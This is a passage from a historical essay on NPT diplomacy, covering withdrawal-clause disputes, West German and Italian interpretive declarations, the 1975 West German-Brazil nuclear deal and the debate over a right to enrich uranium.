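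### Nigeria and Romania try to loosen the clause

On 2 November 1967 Nigeria proposed an amendment that would have met Italy's concern. It would also have let a party withdraw if one or more other states had stayed out of the treaty and their absence endangered the regional balance of power. Italy could then have left because Spain or Egypt had not joined, without waiting for either to build a bomb.

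The Co-Chairmen did not adopt the amendment, and ACDA's history gives no reason. The amendment had an obvious weakness. India, China and France were all likely to stay out of the treaty, so their neighbours could have claimed a right to leave from the first day, and a single refusal to join could have led several states to withdraw. Nigeria may not have considered the point essential. Its next working paper, in February 1968, dealt with peaceful uses and review conferences, and the summary of that paper in the U.S. Department of State's volume does not mention the withdrawal ground.

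Romania, the only communist member of the ENDC that did not support the draft treaty, objected to the requirement that departing states explain their reasons to the Security Council. On 19 October 1967 it proposed dropping that requirement. The two superpowers had written the treaty, and both had a permanent seat and a veto on the Council. A small country that left would therefore have had to justify itself to the governments that would probably object most to its departure.

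The American delegation recommended opposing this change, and Washington agreed. ACDA's history does not record a detailed argument, but the delegation had warned that a long discussion of the Romanian amendments could seriously delay the treaty. The duty to give reasons also served the American aim of discouraging withdrawal, because a government that had to name an extraordinary event publicly would find it harder to leave merely out of dissatisfaction. Romania repeated the proposal on 8 March 1968, three days before the Co-Chairmen submitted their joint draft, and failed again. Brazil also proposed a change to the withdrawal clause and repeated it in 1968, also without success.

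### If NATO dissolved or shrank

West Germany depended for its security on NATO, which might not last as long as the NPT. From August 1969 any NATO member could give notice that it was leaving. France had left the military command in 1966, and some US senators were calling for large troop reductions in Europe. At the council meeting of April 1967, the Belgian representative worried that Europe might face nuclear blackmail if NATO disappeared while the NPT was still in force. Grewe cited the same danger in arguing for a treaty that its parties would have to extend periodically.

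The secret understanding that Schnippenkötter requested in Washington that month would have covered this case. The Americans offered only an oral statement instead, so West Germany would have had no written assurance to produce in a dispute.

Brandt's new government returned to the question of withdrawal in the autumn of 1969, shortly before it signed the treaty. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* reproduces the talking points that the West German delegation took to Washington. Bonn planned to tell the Bundestag that it was joining on the assumption that NATO or a system providing similar security existed. It would add that if NATO were to "dissolve or substantially shrink", West Germany's supreme interests could be in jeopardy, and it would then remain free, together with other European states, to take the necessary security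 measures.

The talking points asked the United States to support this view publicly. They also asked for a new statement on NATO's continued existence, like one Rusk had already made, and for an assurance that Washington would make it in public if necessary. Rusk's statement suggests that American officials preferred to promise that the alliance would last, which was easier than telling Moscow in advance when West Germany might leave the treaty.

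"Substantially shrink" was less clear than "dissolve", and the withdrawal of a few American divisions might have been enough. Since that would not have changed who possessed nuclear weapons, a Soviet lawyer could have argued that it was unrelated to the treaty's subject matter. Bonn could have answered that West Germans had been able to renounce nuclear weapons because American ones protected them, so a weaker guarantee directly affected the renunciation. The clause leaves this judgement to the departing state, so Bonn did not legally need American agreement.

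It needed American support because the Soviet government claimed a right to intervene against West Germany under Articles 53 and 107 of the UN Charter, which concern the enemy states of the Second World War. A West German withdrawal from the NPT might have led Moscow to assert that right. Talks between Bonn and Moscow in early 1969 had not settled the matter, and the U.S. Department of State telegram asked Washington to have ready a statement rejecting the Soviet claim.

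When West Germany signed on 28 November, it stated its understanding that NATO or an equivalent security system would continue to ensure its security and that of its allies. This made public that Bonn was signing as a protected ally, but the understanding specified no consequence if the protection ended and placed no obligation on the United States. It was useful mainly as a warning to Washington that a large troop withdrawal might reopen the question of German nuclear weapons.

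### How close could a party come before leaving?

American officials told Italy in 1967 that the treaty did not prohibit preparing to make a weapon. In May 1968, according to the U.S. Department of State's volume, they told Australia that building a prototype, or components useful only in an explosive, counted as manufacture rather than preparation, but that safeguarded enrichment for a civil programme did not.

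At about the same time, a State Department analyst returned to Rusk's image of pregnancy. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the analyst warned that a state could legally reach that point and then use its right to withdraw. The analyst proposed an American presence around the world so that vulnerable countries would not feel pressed to make the decision. This was close to Bonn's view that its renunciation depended on American protection.

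The withdrawal clause did not reassure the Australian prime minister. The National Security Archive reports that he opposed giving up the nuclear option for as long as 25 years because nobody could know how the situation in the region would develop. The clause formally allowed Australia to leave at any time if that situation became dangerous enough, but he evidently expected leaving to be politically difficult, as the drafters had intended.

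### North Korea's two notices

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal. It joined in 1985 but did not accept comprehensive inspections until 1992. Inspectors then found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and the IAEA demanded access to two more sites. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and what it called the agency's partiality.

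The United States, Britain and Russia, which receive the treaty's ratifications, publicly questioned whether North Korea's stated reasons were extraordinary events related to the subject matter of the treaty, but they claimed no power to reject the notice. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States.

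On 10 January 2003, after expelling the inspectors, North Korea announced that it was ending its 1993 suspension and would leave the treaty the next day, since only one day of the original notice remained. Article X.1 does not mention suspending a notice, so other governments could argue that North Korea had cancelled its first notice and had to wait another three months. Those three months had also passed by April 2003, but the parties never agreed on the country's status. At their meeting that spring, the chairman took charge of North Korea's nameplate so that they did not have to decide.

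The Security Council did not penalize North Korea for withdrawing in 2003. It imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, when it also demanded that the country retract its withdrawal. The requirement to notify the Council had ensured that its members knew about the danger, but the Council can act only if its permanent members allow it, and China in particular did not want sanctions in 2003.

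North Korea started its reactor a few months before it joined the treaty. But it produced plutonium there and did most of the work on its reprocessing plant while it was a party, much as the American analyst had feared in 1968. It also violated its safeguards obligations, so this was not a purely legal "pregnancy". A rule that punished only dishonest members might have covered North Korea, but it would not have stopped a state that prepared openly and then left.

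### Iran's threat to leave

Iran has a stronger case under the wording of the clause than North Korea had. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear facilities, including enrichment plants that had been under IAEA inspection. Attacks on safeguarded plants are extraordinary and relate directly to a treaty that protects peaceful use. Other governments could reply that Iran helped cause the crisis, since the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before the first attack.

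On 16 June an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman said that parliament was preparing a bill to leave the NPT. The law that parliament passed on 25 June instead suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and President Masoud Pezeshkian put it into effect on 2 July. The NPT contains no right to suspend inspections, so Iran's obligations continued. When Britain, France and Germany moved in August to restore UN sanctions, members of parliament again threatened withdrawal, but by the end of 2025 Iran had not given notice.

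Iran had good reasons to threaten to leave the treaty without doing so. It has long defended its enrichment programme by citing its rights under Article IV, and it would lose that argument outside the treaty. Giving notice of withdrawal would also have given its opponents three months to prepare another attack. The IAEA estimated that before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, so other governments would probably have taken notice as a sign that it was seeking a bomb.

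### Attempts to make leaving costlier

Germany, which had once asked for a right to withdraw immediately, was among the first to propose restrictions on withdrawal after North Korea left the treaty. In 2004 it submitted a working paper on strengthening the NPT against withdrawal and non-compliance. The European Union, including Italy, proposed a common approach at the 2005 review conference. The main ideas were that the parties should consult as soon as a state gave notice, that the state should remain responsible for earlier violations, and that it should not be free to use what it had acquired for peaceful purposes to make weapons.

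The Security Council took up several of these ideas in Resolution 1887 of September 2009. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. It also encouraged exporting states to require in their contracts that a customer leaving the treaty return equipment and material if the supplier asks, and that safeguards on them continue. The 2010 review conference recorded wide support for such measures but also reaffirmed each party's right to withdraw.

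Many nonaligned governments object that these proposals, though presented as interpretation, rewrite Article X. They accepted a treaty that lets each party decide for itself whether to withdraw, and they see new conditions as another burden on states without nuclear weapons while disarmament remains slow. A formal amendment is also hardly possible, because it would need the approval of all the nuclear-weapon states and all the parties on the IAEA's board. Even then, a government considering withdrawal could avoid being bound by not ratifying it.

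Export contracts avoid this difficulty because a customer that wants a reactor has to accept the terms. But a supplier can hardly remove a reactor that has been running for years unless the owner cooperates, and it cannot take back what the owner's engineers have learned. The contracts also do not cover plants that a country has built itself. They would have put some pressure on a state that imported its fuel, as West Germany and Italy did in 1969, but much less on North Korea, which had its own uranium and had built its own plutonium plant.

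## What were the guarantees worth once the two states had joined?

West Germany had failed in 1967 to get the Soviet Union to accept its reading of the treaty, but it put that reading on record itself when it joined, and Italy did the same. Both governments could also appeal to Article IV and to the American letters on fuel supply. Less than two months after ratifying, West Germany severely tested these protections by agreeing to sell Brazil a complete nuclear fuel cycle, with plants to enrich uranium, reactors to use it, and a plant to recover plutonium from the spent fuel.

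### Two sets of declarations

Italy made declarations when it signed on 28 January 1969 and when it ratified on 2 May 1975. It held that the treaty did not obstruct European unification and that inspections applied only to nuclear material. It also held that the ban on civil explosives would lapse once engineers could build a device that was clearly not a weapon.

*Record by Booker of Meeting with Majoli* (Booker, 1968) reproduces a memorandum of July 1968 in which the Italian government had argued the point about inspections. Malcolm Booker was an Australian official, and Mario Majoli was Italy's ambassador in Canberra. The United States had told Australia that the treaty allowed plutonium-fuelled and fast reactors under safeguards. According to the Italians, it had also said that the treaty prohibited making parts that might serve in an explosive device. The Italians objected that a plant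 needed no inspection until it processed nuclear material, and that no article of the treaty prohibited making such parts.

Italy wanted Australia's help in persuading the State Department to keep these points out of the Senate's hearings. Booker declined, because Australia wanted Congress to endorse them. The two governments sought much the same freedom for their industries but disagreed about how to protect it. Australia would know from a clear American statement what was safe, but the statement would also settle what was forbidden, which Italy preferred to leave open.

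West Germany's texts were much longer. *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975*, published by IALANA, an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear weapons, reproduces the note and statement of 28 November 1969. The note's part on peaceful use begins with the treaty's limited purpose of stopping non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring nuclear explosives. Bonn concluded that the treaty must never restrict other uses of nuclear energy or hamper research. It cited an American statement at the United Nations in May 1968 that the treaty would not affect fusion research and would make fast breeder reactors more accessible. Breeders produce more fissile material than they consume, so a hostile government was likely to object to them first.

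The note also dealt with the "onus of proof" by stating that merely alleging that something could be used to make weapons was not enough reason to treat a peaceful activity as prohibited, or to refuse to supply information, materials or equipment. This addressed Bonn's old fear that Moscow would accuse a German laboratory of preparing a bomb, and would also have protected German exports and imports.

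Several points concerned discrimination. The treaty was to apply to West Germany as it did to every other party. Bonn would decide for itself which exports required safeguards and would accept only definitions it had expressly approved. It also attached "vital importance" to American and British promises to open their civil plants to inspectors. Those promises took effect in 1978 in Britain and in 1980 in the United States, and France concluded a similar agreement. But the IAEA may inspect only the plants these governments offer, and it selects few of them, so West German and Italian firms still bore a much heavier inspection burden.

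The 1975 ratification declaration reduced all this to six points. One, more openly commercial than before, was that the treaty must not lead to discrimination against the West German nuclear industry in international competition. The declaration left out the onus of proof but referred back to the 1969 texts, so Bonn had not withdrawn its reading on that point.

### What a declaration can do in law

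IALANA's title calls the German texts *Vorbehalte*, or reservations, but they fit the category of interpretive declarations better. A state makes a reservation to exclude or change the effect of a treaty provision for itself. In an interpretive declaration, a state only gives its understanding of what the provision means. Such a declaration cannot release the state from an obligation or bind a party that disagrees.

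A declaration can still affect how a treaty is interpreted. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The context includes a document that one party issued when concluding the treaty, if the other parties accepted it as related to the treaty. Later practice also counts if it shows that the parties agree on a meaning. The German readings could therefore have become authoritative, but only if other governments agreed to them.

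The West German government suggested that it had something close to this. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973), the bill to approve the treaty, it told parliament that nobody had contradicted its note and statement. However, the International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts, concluded in 2011 that silence alone does not count as approval of an interpretive declaration. The government also wrote in the bill that the Soviet Union had received the American interpretations of April 1967 without comment. That may be true of the meeting itself, but a month later Roshchin told the Americans that unilateral interpretations would not bind Moscow.

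West Germans also read a firmer text than foreign governments did. The German version of the note sets out the *Voraussetzungen* (which can mean "assumptions" or "preconditions") under which Bonn was signing. The English translation refers only to Bonn's "understanding of the basis of that Treaty". The difference matters because a state that makes its consent conditional on an interpretation comes close to making a reservation, to which other parties may object.

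The British government disagreed with Italy's interpretation of Articles I and II on civil nuclear explosives, according to the Wilson Center's *MAE Cable on Italian Ratification of the NPT* (1976). The disagreement had no practical effect, because nobody had built a civil nuclear explosive that differed from a weapon. The NPT provides no court that could have settled the dispute.

### Which readings did Washington support?

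Before signing, West Germany asked the United States to confirm that it agreed in principle with the German interpretations and would support them in a dispute. The talking points for this request, which the U.S. Department of State has published, show that the two governments did not fully agree.

| Subject | American position before West Germany signed |
|---|---|
| Limited purpose of the treaty | Rusk told the Senate in July 1968 that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited |
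| Freedom of research | An American statement at the United Nations in May 1968 gave a public assurance, including on breeders and fusion |
| Onus of proof | Washington raised points about the German reading in March 1969 |
| Exchange of information | Washington raised points in the same paper |
| Exports that require safeguards | Washington told Bonn in August 1968 that each exporting country would decide |
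| Inspection of American civil plants | President Johnson promised it in December 1967, and President Nixon confirmed the promise |

Bonn believed its reply of April 1969 had cleared up the American points on the burden of proof and on information. It still offered to let Washington reword the purpose of these two interpretations, and of its interpretation on peaceful explosions. The published note has no separate section on the supply of fissionable material, which the talking points had listed, and its section on explosives is a paragraph shorter. American objections may explain these cuts.

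The United States could easily say that research was unrestricted, because this did not oblige it to do anything. But a promise never to refuse a sale on suspicion alone would have limited its export policy. Bonn therefore had the least certain support on the points where it most needed American restraint.

### Sharing the centrifuge

Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs need. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium compound so fast that the heavier isotope moves outwards, and a series of machines repeats the process until the concentration of the lighter one is high enough. The same technology can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. A centrifuge plant uses far less electricity than the older American plants and is easier to hide.

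West Germany and the Netherlands were developing centrifuges together while the treaty was being negotiated. In May 1968 Rolf Ramisch of the West German foreign ministry told Australian diplomats in New York that both countries would say the treaty did not oblige them to withhold information about the technology. According to a cable to Australia's Department of External Affairs (1968), the two countries would judge each transfer by their own political and economic interests. Ramisch added that West Germany, Italy and Japan had told Washington that the treaty must not inhibit enrichment. He thought nobody could uphold a stricter interpretation if the treaty was to attract enough support.

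The wording of the treaty supports this view. Article III.2 requires safeguards when a party supplies fissile material or the equipment to produce it, but does not mention information. Article I's ban on helping others make weapons applies only to the nuclear-weapon states. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to seek or receive such help, but building an enrichment plant for reactor fuel is not making a weapon.

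Schnippenkötter went much further in the same conversations, saying that the ban on manufacture allowed any nuclear work short of assembling a weapon or explosive device. This conflicted with the American answer to Australia that making components useful only in an explosive already counted as manufacture. The case for centrifuge cooperation did not depend on his view, because a civil enrichment plant was lawful under either definition.

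In March 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty to develop enrichment technology together, which led to the enrichment company Urenco. This was a success for the civil guarantees. West Germany gained a share in a technology that reduced its dependence on American enrichment, and a plant opened on its own territory, at Gronau, in 1985. Italy bought a share in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company founded in 1973. In 1967 Italian scientists had asked Washington whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty would allow a joint European plant of this kind.

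But the partnership also required West Germany to get its partners' agreement before exporting the technology. The danger of sharing it became clear in the mid-1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where they helped its weapons programme.

### A complete fuel cycle for Brazil

On 27 June 1975 West Germany and Brazil signed a nuclear agreement. It provided for eight power stations over 15 years, according to *From Bonn with love*, a study of West German interests in the deal. According to Hilfrich's *Roots of Animosity* (2014), the sale itself covered two stations, and the other six were planned for later. The deal also included enrichment, reprocessing and the training of Brazilian staff. At about 12 billion marks, it was West Germany's largest export contract up to then.

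Bonn had first wanted to supply centrifuges, but the British and Dutch governments vetoed this. The agreement therefore provided for the jet nozzle, a German process that separates isotopes by sending uranium gas along a tightly curved wall. The process used much more electricity than a centrifuge and had not been proven on an industrial scale. The sale also gave German engineers a chance to make it commercially viable.

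The government had strong economic reasons for the deal. Helmut Schmidt, who had succeeded Brandt as chancellor in 1974, faced a recession. *From Bonn with love* reports that his government expected the deal to create more than 100,000 jobs over 15 years. German demand accounted for only 40 per cent of the nuclear industry's business. Kraftwerk Union, a joint company of Siemens and AEG, would supply the reactors. Bonn had tried to protect the two parent firms' exports in 1967.

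Brazil had first approached the American company Westinghouse, but Washington would not let it export enrichment or reprocessing technology. American enrichment supplies had also become less reliable. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new orders because its plants were fully booked, and it made some existing contracts, including Brazil's, conditional. Rusk's 1967 letter had promised West Germany fuel for reactors it exported only as far as American capacity allowed. That limit had now been reached, which strengthened Brazil's wish for its own plants.

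### Bonn's appeal to the treaty

German negotiators relied on Article IV, which provides for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. But Article IV gives rights to parties to the treaty, and Brazil had refused to join. Brazil therefore had no claim to receive anything, and West Germany's right to take part in an exchange did not clearly extend to trade with an outsider. Article III.2 gave Bonn a better argument, because it lets a party supply any non-nuclear-weapon state, inside or outside the treaty, if safeguards apply to the nuclear material. The sale to Brazil was therefore lawful, though it is doubtful that the treaty gave Bonn a right to make it.

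West Germany, Brazil and the IAEA signed a safeguards agreement for the deal on 26 February 1976 (IAEA, *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 26 February 1976*, 1976). The United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1976) lists it next to a similar agreement from the following month between the IAEA, France and Pakistan. French firms were planning to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, so West Germany was not yet the only supplier making such a deal.

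Schmidt's claim that Brazil had accepted greater non-proliferation duties than the NPT would have imposed was at best half true. The agreement did cover German-supplied plants that might otherwise have had no inspection, and its safeguards, unlike those under the NPT, could not be ended by withdrawing from the treaty. But as an NPT party, Brazil would have had to accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities and renounce all nuclear explosives. Instead, it accepted duties only for what came out of the German deal and could run other plants without inspection.

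West Germany also argued that it had to honour a signed contract and that refusing the technology to developing countries would deepen the division between nuclear haves and have-nots. Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher called the American approach "technological colonialism". West Germany had earlier complained about inequality on its own behalf, and it now made the same complaint for Brazil.

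Some West German diplomats were unconvinced by the deal. Hellmuth Roth, the foreign ministry's disarmament specialist, warned before the signing that it was a "self-delusion" to think it served non-proliferation, and asked whether Bonn was content with a policy based on a legalistic reading of the treaty. Genscher suggested consultations, but they never took place.

### The Ford administration objects mildly

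India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a civil research reactor, had changed American views. President Gerald Ford's officials no longer believed that inspections were enough if a country owned the plants that produced bomb material. In March 1975 they asked West Germany to delay the agreement until the main exporting countries had agreed on common rules.

The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy* records Bonn's reply. The West German ambassador, Berndt von Staden, said his government saw little chance of a common policy and would not wait any longer, given the "legitimate interests of our nuclear industry". Fred Iklé, who now directed ACDA, answered that the IAEA had too few inspectors and would find a reprocessing plant especially hard to monitor. He also questioned Brazil's motives, noting that the United States had more than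 50 reactors but no reprocessing plant in operation.

Iklé also raised the case of Iran. Washington had refused to let Iran store plutonium from American fuel on its own territory, although Iran belonged to the NPT. It would be awkward if Brazil, which had rejected the treaty, obtained more generous terms from West Germany.

These objections had little force because Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, did not press them. Ford did not raise the subject when he met his German visitors shortly before the signing. Kissinger expressed doubts in 1976, after West Germany had begun planning a similar sale to Iran, but he did not want to coerce an ally. His adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt said that cutting off nuclear fuel to the allies would be the "death knell for NATO". The United States could hardly exploit West Germany's dependence on American fuel without damaging the alliance, though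 that dependence had looked like a German weakness in 1967.

### Carter tries to stop the deal

Jimmy Carter had promised in his election campaign to stop the sale. After he won in November 1976, Vice President-elect Walter Mondale asked Schmidt to take no further steps before the inauguration, and Schmidt held back the blueprints for the plants.

The talks in Washington in February 1977 went badly. Peter Hermes, the under-secretary who represented West Germany, had no authority to renegotiate the deal with Brazil. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, warned that Brazil could use the German technology to make a bomb. Joseph Nye, another State Department official, argued that the NPT was no longer enough and that all suppliers should stop exporting reprocessing technology while they studied the problem.

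The Americans did not accuse West Germany of breaking the treaty and, according to Hilfrich, could not deny that it was entitled to export nuclear technology. The declarations and Article IV had achieved part of their purpose, since Bonn did not have to defend the legality of the sale. But Washington questioned whether the sale was safe.

Carter's officials proposed that the United States guarantee enriched uranium for Brazil's reactors, so that Brazil would not need its own enrichment and reprocessing plants. Hermes replied that recent American deliveries to Brazil and Europe had been late. The next day he added that American fuel would compete with uranium that Urenco was due to supply. Brazil rejected the proposal too, because it would have made the country permanently dependent.

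At the end of March, Schmidt learned that Carter would soon make a major statement on non-proliferation and wanted a German response within 72 hours. He ordered the blueprints sent to Brazil before Carter spoke. Public American pressure had made it harder for him to compromise, since he would have lost face before parliament and industry. In June, however, his government announced that it would license no more exports of reprocessing plants or technology. It exempted the Brazilian contract but quietly dropped the plan for Iran.

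France may have influenced that decision more than the United States did. French officials had first seemed to side with Bonn, but by late 1977 they had decided to cancel the Pakistani plant. As a nuclear-weapon state with its own reprocessing industry, France could sell reprocessing services to other countries, and it expected this to be more profitable than selling them plants. West Germany had no comparable service to offer. France's nuclear status had given it the commercial advantage that Bonn had feared, and Article IV did nothing to offset it.

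The Dutch caused further trouble because they did not want Urenco to fuel the Brazilian reactors without tougher conditions. Additional safeguards settled the matter only temporarily. Schmidt concluded that West Germany needed its own enrichment plant.

Washington never managed to stop the deal, but Brazil ran short of money, and the two sides cut the programme back and effectively halted it at the end of the 1970s. The deal produced only one working reactor, which began operating in 2000. In 1978 Brazil also began a separate nuclear programme outside international inspection. That programme developed its own centrifuges and became publicly known in the 1980s.

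Critics in West Germany later argued that Brazil had misused German technology for this secret programme. *From Bonn with love* notes that the programme had a separate organisation and budget, which weakens the charge but does not rule out that people passed on what they knew. Hilfrich suggests instead that Brazil turned to its own programme because the German deal had not given it a full fuel cycle. Either way, the safeguards that Schmidt had praised did not prevent unsafeguarded work elsewhere in the country. Brazil later accepted full inspections and, as Nuclear Engineering International reports, joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1996.

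### New restrictions without an amendment

Exporting states tightened their rules in two forums. The first worked out which goods fell under Article III.2. An IAEA circular of September 1974 published letters from several governments on the subject. A common list applied only to governments that adopted it, which was consistent with West Germany's position that each party decided for itself.

The second forum met in London from 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In January 1978 its 15 members, including West Germany and Italy, informed the IAEA of common guidelines. The members agreed to "exercise restraint" in supplying enrichment and reprocessing plants and to require safeguards on plants that a customer built with transferred technology. West Germany could accept these rules because they did not prohibit the Brazilian sale.

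The guidelines are not a treaty, and members apply them through their own export laws. Members did not need to amend Article IV, because it never required a government to approve a particular sale. Buying an enrichment plant became much harder, although a customer could still claim a right to build one.

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 required most non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities if they wanted American exports. It also required the president to renegotiate existing cooperation agreements so that customers would need American consent before reprocessing fuel of American origin. Countries that refused to renegotiate could lose their supplies.

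West Germany already accepted full inspections, so its main problem with the law was the consent rule. It had said in 1969 that fuel contracts should be free from additional political or administrative restrictions, and the rule was such a restriction. Schmidt called the law an "unfriendly act" and a "breach of law". His legal complaint was weaker under the NPT than under the supply agreement between the United States and Euratom, which Washington wanted to change before it expired. Rusk's fuel letter did not help his case, because it had made the American commitment subject to legislation.

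American exports to Euratom countries stopped for a few months in 1978, until Euratom agreed to discuss the issue. Carter and his successors then exempted Euratom year after year, and a new agreement followed only in the 1990s. West Germany and Italy kept their fuel, but they owed this more to their importance as allies and customers than to a legal guarantee, so a less important country could not have expected the same treatment.

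For many years, West Germany resisted making exports conditional on inspection of all the recipient's nuclear activities, and it continued to supply some countries that did not accept such inspections. It changed this policy in 1990. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made such inspections a general condition for major exports in 1992 and tightened its criteria for enrichment and reprocessing exports in 2011.

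### Is there a right to enrich?

Article IV does not mention enrichment, but Iran and many nonaligned governments argue that its phrase "production and use of nuclear energy" includes making the fuel. On their reading, a state may build every part of the fuel cycle as long as its purposes are peaceful and it accepts inspections.

Much in the negotiating record supports this reading. West Germany, Italy and Japan insisted that the treaty must not inhibit enrichment, and the United States told Australia that safeguarded enrichment for civil use was not weapons manufacture. The treaty also lets Japan, the Netherlands and Germany enrich uranium without a special exemption.

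The United States and several of its allies give more weight to the condition that peaceful use must conform to the treaty. Article IV requires conformity with Articles I and II, and in 1995 the parties added Article III in their agreed principles. A state that hides material from inspectors therefore weakens its claim to peaceful use. American officials have also argued that the treaty grants no specific right to enrich, even if it does not prohibit enrichment.

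Both sides can be partly right. A party that complies with the treaty may enrich uranium, because nothing in the text forbids it. But other states need not sell it the technology, and it can accept limits in a separate agreement, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009 when it gave up enrichment in return for American nuclear cooperation. What happens after a violation is less clear, because the NPT does not specify how a state loses the protection of Article IV, for how long, or who decides.

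In 2003, Germany, Britain and France began pressing Iran to suspend enrichment. In a 2004 agreement with Iran, they acknowledged that suspension would be voluntary and not a legal obligation. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005, and the Security Council made suspension mandatory in 2006. Iran's complaint that others were restricting its rights on mere suspicion resembled West Germany's 1969 interpretation of the treaty on the burden of proof. Germany could answer that, after the board's finding, the case no longer rested on allegations alone.

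The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran enrich uranium to a low level under strict limits, without settling whether it had a right to do so. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran expanded its programme far beyond those limits. In August 2025 the European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions, including the demand to suspend enrichment. The sanctions took effect again in late September, but Iran, Russia and China rejected this as invalid. At the end of 2025, the United States was still demanding that Iran give up enrichment altogether, and Iran still refused.

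Allied governments still use wording that avoids the issue. In a 2022 statement, Italy supported the "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy "in conformity with the Treaty", which fits either reading. The United States has treated enrichment differently in the case of a trusted ally, South Korea. In November 2025 it said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing there, subject to American law and the two countries' cooperation agreement.

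## Were the demands about industry or about keeping a nuclear option?

Nearly everything West Germany and Italy requested for their civil industries would also have helped a government that wanted to be able to build a bomb later. The right to enrich uranium, for example, serves both purposes. The wording of the demands therefore does not show why the two governments made them. Better evidence comes from internal papers and from how each government responded when Washington refused or granted a demand.

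### Four explanations

Officials at the time and historians since have suggested four motives, each of which would have led to different behaviour:

- The governments wanted to protect reactor sales, fuel supplies and research. They should then have relaxed once they had assurances on these, and cared little about how long the treaty lasted.
- They wanted equal status with France and Britain. They should then have objected to permanent inequality even where it cost them no business, and accepted prestige as compensation.
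- They wanted to keep a future national or European weapon possible. They should then have fought hardest over duration, withdrawal and the rights of a united Europe.
- Opponents of the treaty wanted to delay it. No concession should then have made them willing to sign.

| Demand | What the government did | Motives it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful explosions (West Germany) | Let the complaint fade within a month | None strongly |
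| Protection for research, fuel and exports (West Germany) | Repeated it from February 1967 until the ratification declaration of 1975 | Industry, weapons option |
| Immediate withdrawal under nuclear blackmail (West Germany) | Failed to get it, then stated at signature that it relied on NATO's protection | Security, weapons option |
| Individual right to leave after a fixed term (Italy) | Pressed for it until February 1968, then signed without it | Status, weapons option |
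| Freedom for European unification (Italy) | Declared it at signature and again at ratification | Status, European weapon |

Commercial interest cannot explain the campaign for a time limit on the treaty. A reactor company would have gained little from its government's right to leave, because leaving would have put the company's supply of American fuel at risk. But Bonn quickly backed down on civil nuclear explosions, which is evidence that it was not determined to acquire its own nuclear weapons, though it may simply have seen that Washington would not give way.

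The two governments also influenced each other. Nuti found that Chancellor Kiesinger and the Italian prime minister, Aldo Moro, repeatedly discussed how to coordinate their criticism. They wanted to hide this cooperation because it would have recalled their countries' wartime alliance. An Italian demand may therefore partly reflect a German motive, and vice versa.

### The search for a "good NPT"

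West German opponents of the treaty disagreed about tactics. Strauß wanted to reject it outright. Others, whom their critics called "fundamentalists", held out for a "good NPT" that they thought unattainable. In his introduction to the West German documents published by the Wilson Center, the historian Andreas Lutsch names Schnippenkötter and Grewe among the most knowledgeable supporters of this approach.

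Lutsch's source for the phrase is a letter of 4 April 1967 by Alois Mertes, a diplomat in Schnippenkötter's department. Grewe presented Bonn's requests to NATO's council the same day, and Schnippenkötter went to Washington a week later. Some of the men who presented West Germany's demands to its allies thus hoped to keep the country out of the treaty. But Brandt, who later wanted to sign, had made many of the same requests on industry's behalf, so an ambassador could use his minister's sincere demand as a delaying tactic.

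Strauß thought the tactic was dangerous. In late summer 1968 he told party colleagues that it had been a "big mistake" to let Brandt and the Foreign Office enter detailed negotiations, which he thought obscured the treaty's main problems. He may also have seen that each improvement in the text made the treaty harder to refuse. He was prepared to end his party's parliamentary partnership with Kiesinger's Christian Democrats if the government signed.

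By then Bonn had received most of what it would get, including Article IV and the American fuel letter. After Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Kiesinger asked the Foreign Office what would happen if West Germany did not sign. Grewe replied that the treaty's failure would benefit NATO and was probably even necessary for the alliance's survival. He admitted that West Germany would severely strain relations if it caused that failure, but thought the country could get through the crisis. Schnippenkötter expected little objective damage and "a certain annoyance" among American Democrats.

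In Lutsch's summary, these answers dealt with alliances and great-power politics and did not mention industry. The ambassador in Moscow, Helmut Allardt, was more willing to compromise. He advised signing in Washington and London under certain conditions, and in Moscow only if the Soviet government was accommodating. Otto Hauber, a disarmament specialist in the Foreign Office who had to prepare an overall assessment, reported that he could find no common ground between the three ambassadors' views and his own.

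Lutsch's documents contain little evidence that the concessions won over committed opponents. In November 1967, seven months after Knappstein had declared West Germany's main concerns satisfied, an American diplomat reported that none of the 50 or 60 top politicians and officials in Bonn supported the treaty. In a July 1968 letter to Kiesinger, Brandt argued for signing on the grounds that the credibility of détente depended on it. According to the National Security Archive, Kiesinger never approved the treaty, and West Germany signed only after Brandt replaced him.

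The concessions may still have helped the growing number of sceptics who reluctantly accepted the treaty to do so. They also gave Brandt's government results to present to parliament. A wish to delay the treaty therefore explains the conduct of influential officials better than that of the government as a whole. The commercial demands were more than a pretext, because Bonn continued to defend its nuclear industry after it ratified the treaty in 1975 and could no longer delay it.

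### Did Bonn keep a weapons option?

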